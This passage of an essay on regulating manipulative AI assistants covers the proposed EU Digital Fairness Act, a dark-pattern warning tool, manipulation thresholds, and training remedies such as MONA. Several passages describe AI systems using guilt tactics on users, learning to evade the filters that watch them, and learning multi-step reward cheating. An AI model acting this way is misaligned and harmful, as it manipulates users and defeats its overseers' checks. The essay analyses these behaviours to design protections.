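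The proposal also covers personal agents. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose whether their agent must ask before each purchase, before certain purchases or never. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user had chosen never to be asked. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports a law firm's doubts about whether the wording covers commission paid after a sale, or an agent run by the seller itself.

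This rule would cover biased advice however the agent worded it, because it depends on who pays the provider. But it relies on disclosure, and the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment had little clear effect. Asking for confirmation as well might work better, though nobody has tested that combination. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but leave open whether it would protect people well from AI agents and personalised prices.

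### The box and the assistant under each law

EU rules on air fares require customers to opt in to any extras, so sellers can't add them with a pre-ticked box. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to ebookers, a travel site that had added cancellation insurance to flight bookings by default. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposed act would ban pre-ticked boxes in all circumstances. It doesn't matter whether a designer or a learning system ticked the box, because anyone who opens the page can see it.

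| Rule | Pre-ticked insurance box | Assistant that discourages some cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Unlikely to apply, because the harm is small | Applies only if significant harm is likely |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Doesn't apply to an airline's own site | Doesn't apply to most subscription apps |
| EU and UK consumer law | Illegal for flight extras | Illegal if it is likely to distort the decision to cancel |
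| US federal law | Depends on whether the page misleads customers | Illegal if cancelling is no longer simple |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Always illegal | Illegal if manipulative, and users could avoid it with a cancellation function |

The assistant is hard to regulate mainly because evidence is hard to get. A regulator who cancels a test account may not see any manipulation. British law already makes the operator responsible for what the assistant does, and the Digital Fairness Act would give European authorities a clearer power to demand evidence of the assistant's effects.

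A cancellation button that works without a conversation is a more robust remedy, because nobody has to identify the tactic. Even if the assistant learned new ways to make people feel guilty, a subscriber who pressed the button wouldn't see them while cancelling. But the assistant could still try to influence her during the rest of the month, for example by mentioning on the 27th how much progress she would lose.

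### Warnings during a conversation

Users could also run their own software to watch for manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when it detects a dark pattern. A separate language model reads each exchange and looks for five types: flattery, bias towards a brand, claims to have human feelings or memories, topics the user didn't ask about, and harmful suggestions.

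The test had 150 participants, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a presentation about social media. At ten fixed points, the chatbot received an instruction to use one of the five dark patterns, and the participant then had to make a choice. For instance, it warmly praised a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the conversations, and each found a dark pattern in 88% of the places where the chatbot had been told to use one.

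One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. In the last two groups, the dog barked as a warning during the conversation. One group could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

Only the warning that people could dismiss clearly worked. It cut the share of the chatbot's suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the version requiring a reply would work best, but people who saw it followed 63.0% of suggestions, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that requiring a reply works less well than letting people dismiss the warning, but it gives no reason to put users to the extra trouble.

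Participants could also flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged one that actually was. The successful warning did not significantly increase flagging, so it changed what people did without making them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. They may simply have become warier of the chatbot, which would help protect them from a bad adviser but could also put them off good advice. Following a suggestion was not always a mistake, since a flattering message might contain a sensible one.

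The 18-point fall is encouraging, but the experiment tested five known patterns at fixed points in the conversation. The detector relies on written definitions of those patterns, so it could miss other tactics. A chatbot that kept learning from users who had the detector might also drop the sentences that triggered it, much as the booking chatbot switched to a tactic that its filter seldom caught. The tags that Smith and colleagues tested reduced an adviser's influence by more, but they also labelled known tactics, and the adviser did not learn to avoid being tagged.

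Warnings may also become less effective with repetition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people came to ignore repeated warnings, although varying the warnings' appearance slowed this down. A system that tracked outcomes, such as how often people with similar requests ended up with the most expensive policy, might catch new tactics better than one that reads sentences. It would need data from many users, which a tool running in one person's browser doesn't have.

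### Manipulation thresholds at AI companies

Some AI companies have policies that require extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI's original 2023 framework rated models for persuasion, but the April 2025 version dropped that category and left the risk to the company's rules on model behaviour and use.

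A threshold based on ability has an advantage over a list of dark patterns because it applies whichever tactic the model uses. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments at Google DeepMind offer one way to measure this ability. But the threshold is meant for severe harm, so a model could stay well below it and still persuade many people to buy unsuitable insurance. The threshold also applies only to the model the company tests. An operator may later train that model on its own sales data or connect it to software that selects the best-selling replies, and the original test would not cover what the resulting system learned.

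### Separating the adviser from sales

An operator could separate the system that gives advice from the one that handles sales, payment and promotions. The advice system would have no information about commissions, and its training would not reward purchases. Since the end of 2012, Britain has similarly banned human financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommend.

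Separation removes the control incentive rather than banning specific tactics, so it should also prevent tactics nobody has thought of. It is still a proposal for AI advisers, since no experiment has compared a separated adviser with one trained on sales. It could also fail unnoticed if managers try out four versions of the adviser and keep the one that sells most, because this reconnects the adviser to sales without changing its training. Separation also wouldn't prevent bias from other sources, such as the bias in the agents that recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users.

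A less drastic option is to change what the operator rewards the system for. In an invented example, 100 people ask to cancel an app subscription. After a plain reply, 20 stay, of whom 16 use the app the next month and 4 don't. After a guilt-inducing reply, 30 stay, of whom 18 use it and 12 don't. An operator that counts everyone who stays will prefer the guilt-inducing reply, by 30 to 20. One that adds a point for each person who stays and uses the app, and subtracts a point for each who stays and doesn't, will prefer the plain reply, by 12 to 6. But a system could also raise this score by making the app harder to stop using.

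### Removing the reward for long-run influence

Other proposals change how a system learns over time. One would reward it for the clicks a user would have made with her original preferences, but this is still mostly theoretical. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar introduced a related method called MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), which researchers have tested, but not on people. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of whether the action is a good step towards the goal. The system gets no credit for later gains that the action leads to.

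In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the first exposure would score −100, and the later rewards would not make up for it unless the overseer approved of converting him. The team tested MONA on three tasks: writing code together with its tests, reviewing loan applications and moving boxes in a simple grid. Systems trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to cheat over several steps in all three, and MONA prevented this. These results are good evidence that the method can block plans the overseer doesn't understand, as a safeguard against self-taught tactics must, but none of the tasks involved changing a person's mind.

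MONA would do little about the cancellation assistant if each conversation counted as one step. A guilt-inducing message is rewarded within minutes, so a system that ignored later rewards would still learn to send it. The operator would have to penalise the message directly or stop rewarding retention. Penalties have been tested more and reduced prohibited tactics in the Old Bailey experiment, but they work only on tactics that someone has listed. Ordinary safety examples can even make a harmful chatbot look safer than it is.

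### The case against broad rules

Banning AI systems from adapting their influence to each person is one possible response to these gaps, but it would also ban some good advice. For example, a subscriber who is short of money may want to cancel because she doesn't know that a cheaper plan exists. An assistant that tells her about the plan, but doesn't tell people who can easily afford the full price, is also discouraging only some users from cancelling. The ban would therefore cover this assistant as well as manipulative ones, and many businesses would probably respond by removing it.

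The CMA expects personal agents to most benefit people who lack the time or confidence to compare tariffs and switch suppliers. It opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" because it believes this would harm innovation and growth, a position that may partly reflect its duty to support growth. Its point about vulnerable consumers is still a good one, because they would lose most if companies offered everyone the same generic advice. The Digital Fairness Act tries to allow for this by keeping student discounts and other beneficial personalisation legal.

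Rules that require proof of harm avoid banning good advice, but proving harm can require a large trial. Suppose an AI assistant targets one in ten of the people who try to cancel a subscription, and its messages raise the share of them who stay from 20% to 30%. Across everyone who tries to cancel, the share rises only from 20% to 21%. A trial would need about 26,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An investigator who knew whom the assistant targeted could test only those people, and would need about 300 in each arm.

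The operator could run the larger trial cheaply by giving a random group of subscribers a plain cancellation page for a few months, but an outsider would need the operator's help to run it. This is a strong argument for requiring large operators to test their own systems against a plain alternative and keep the results for regulators. The requirement would suit small companies less well, because one with only a few hundred cancellations a year could never collect enough data to clear itself.
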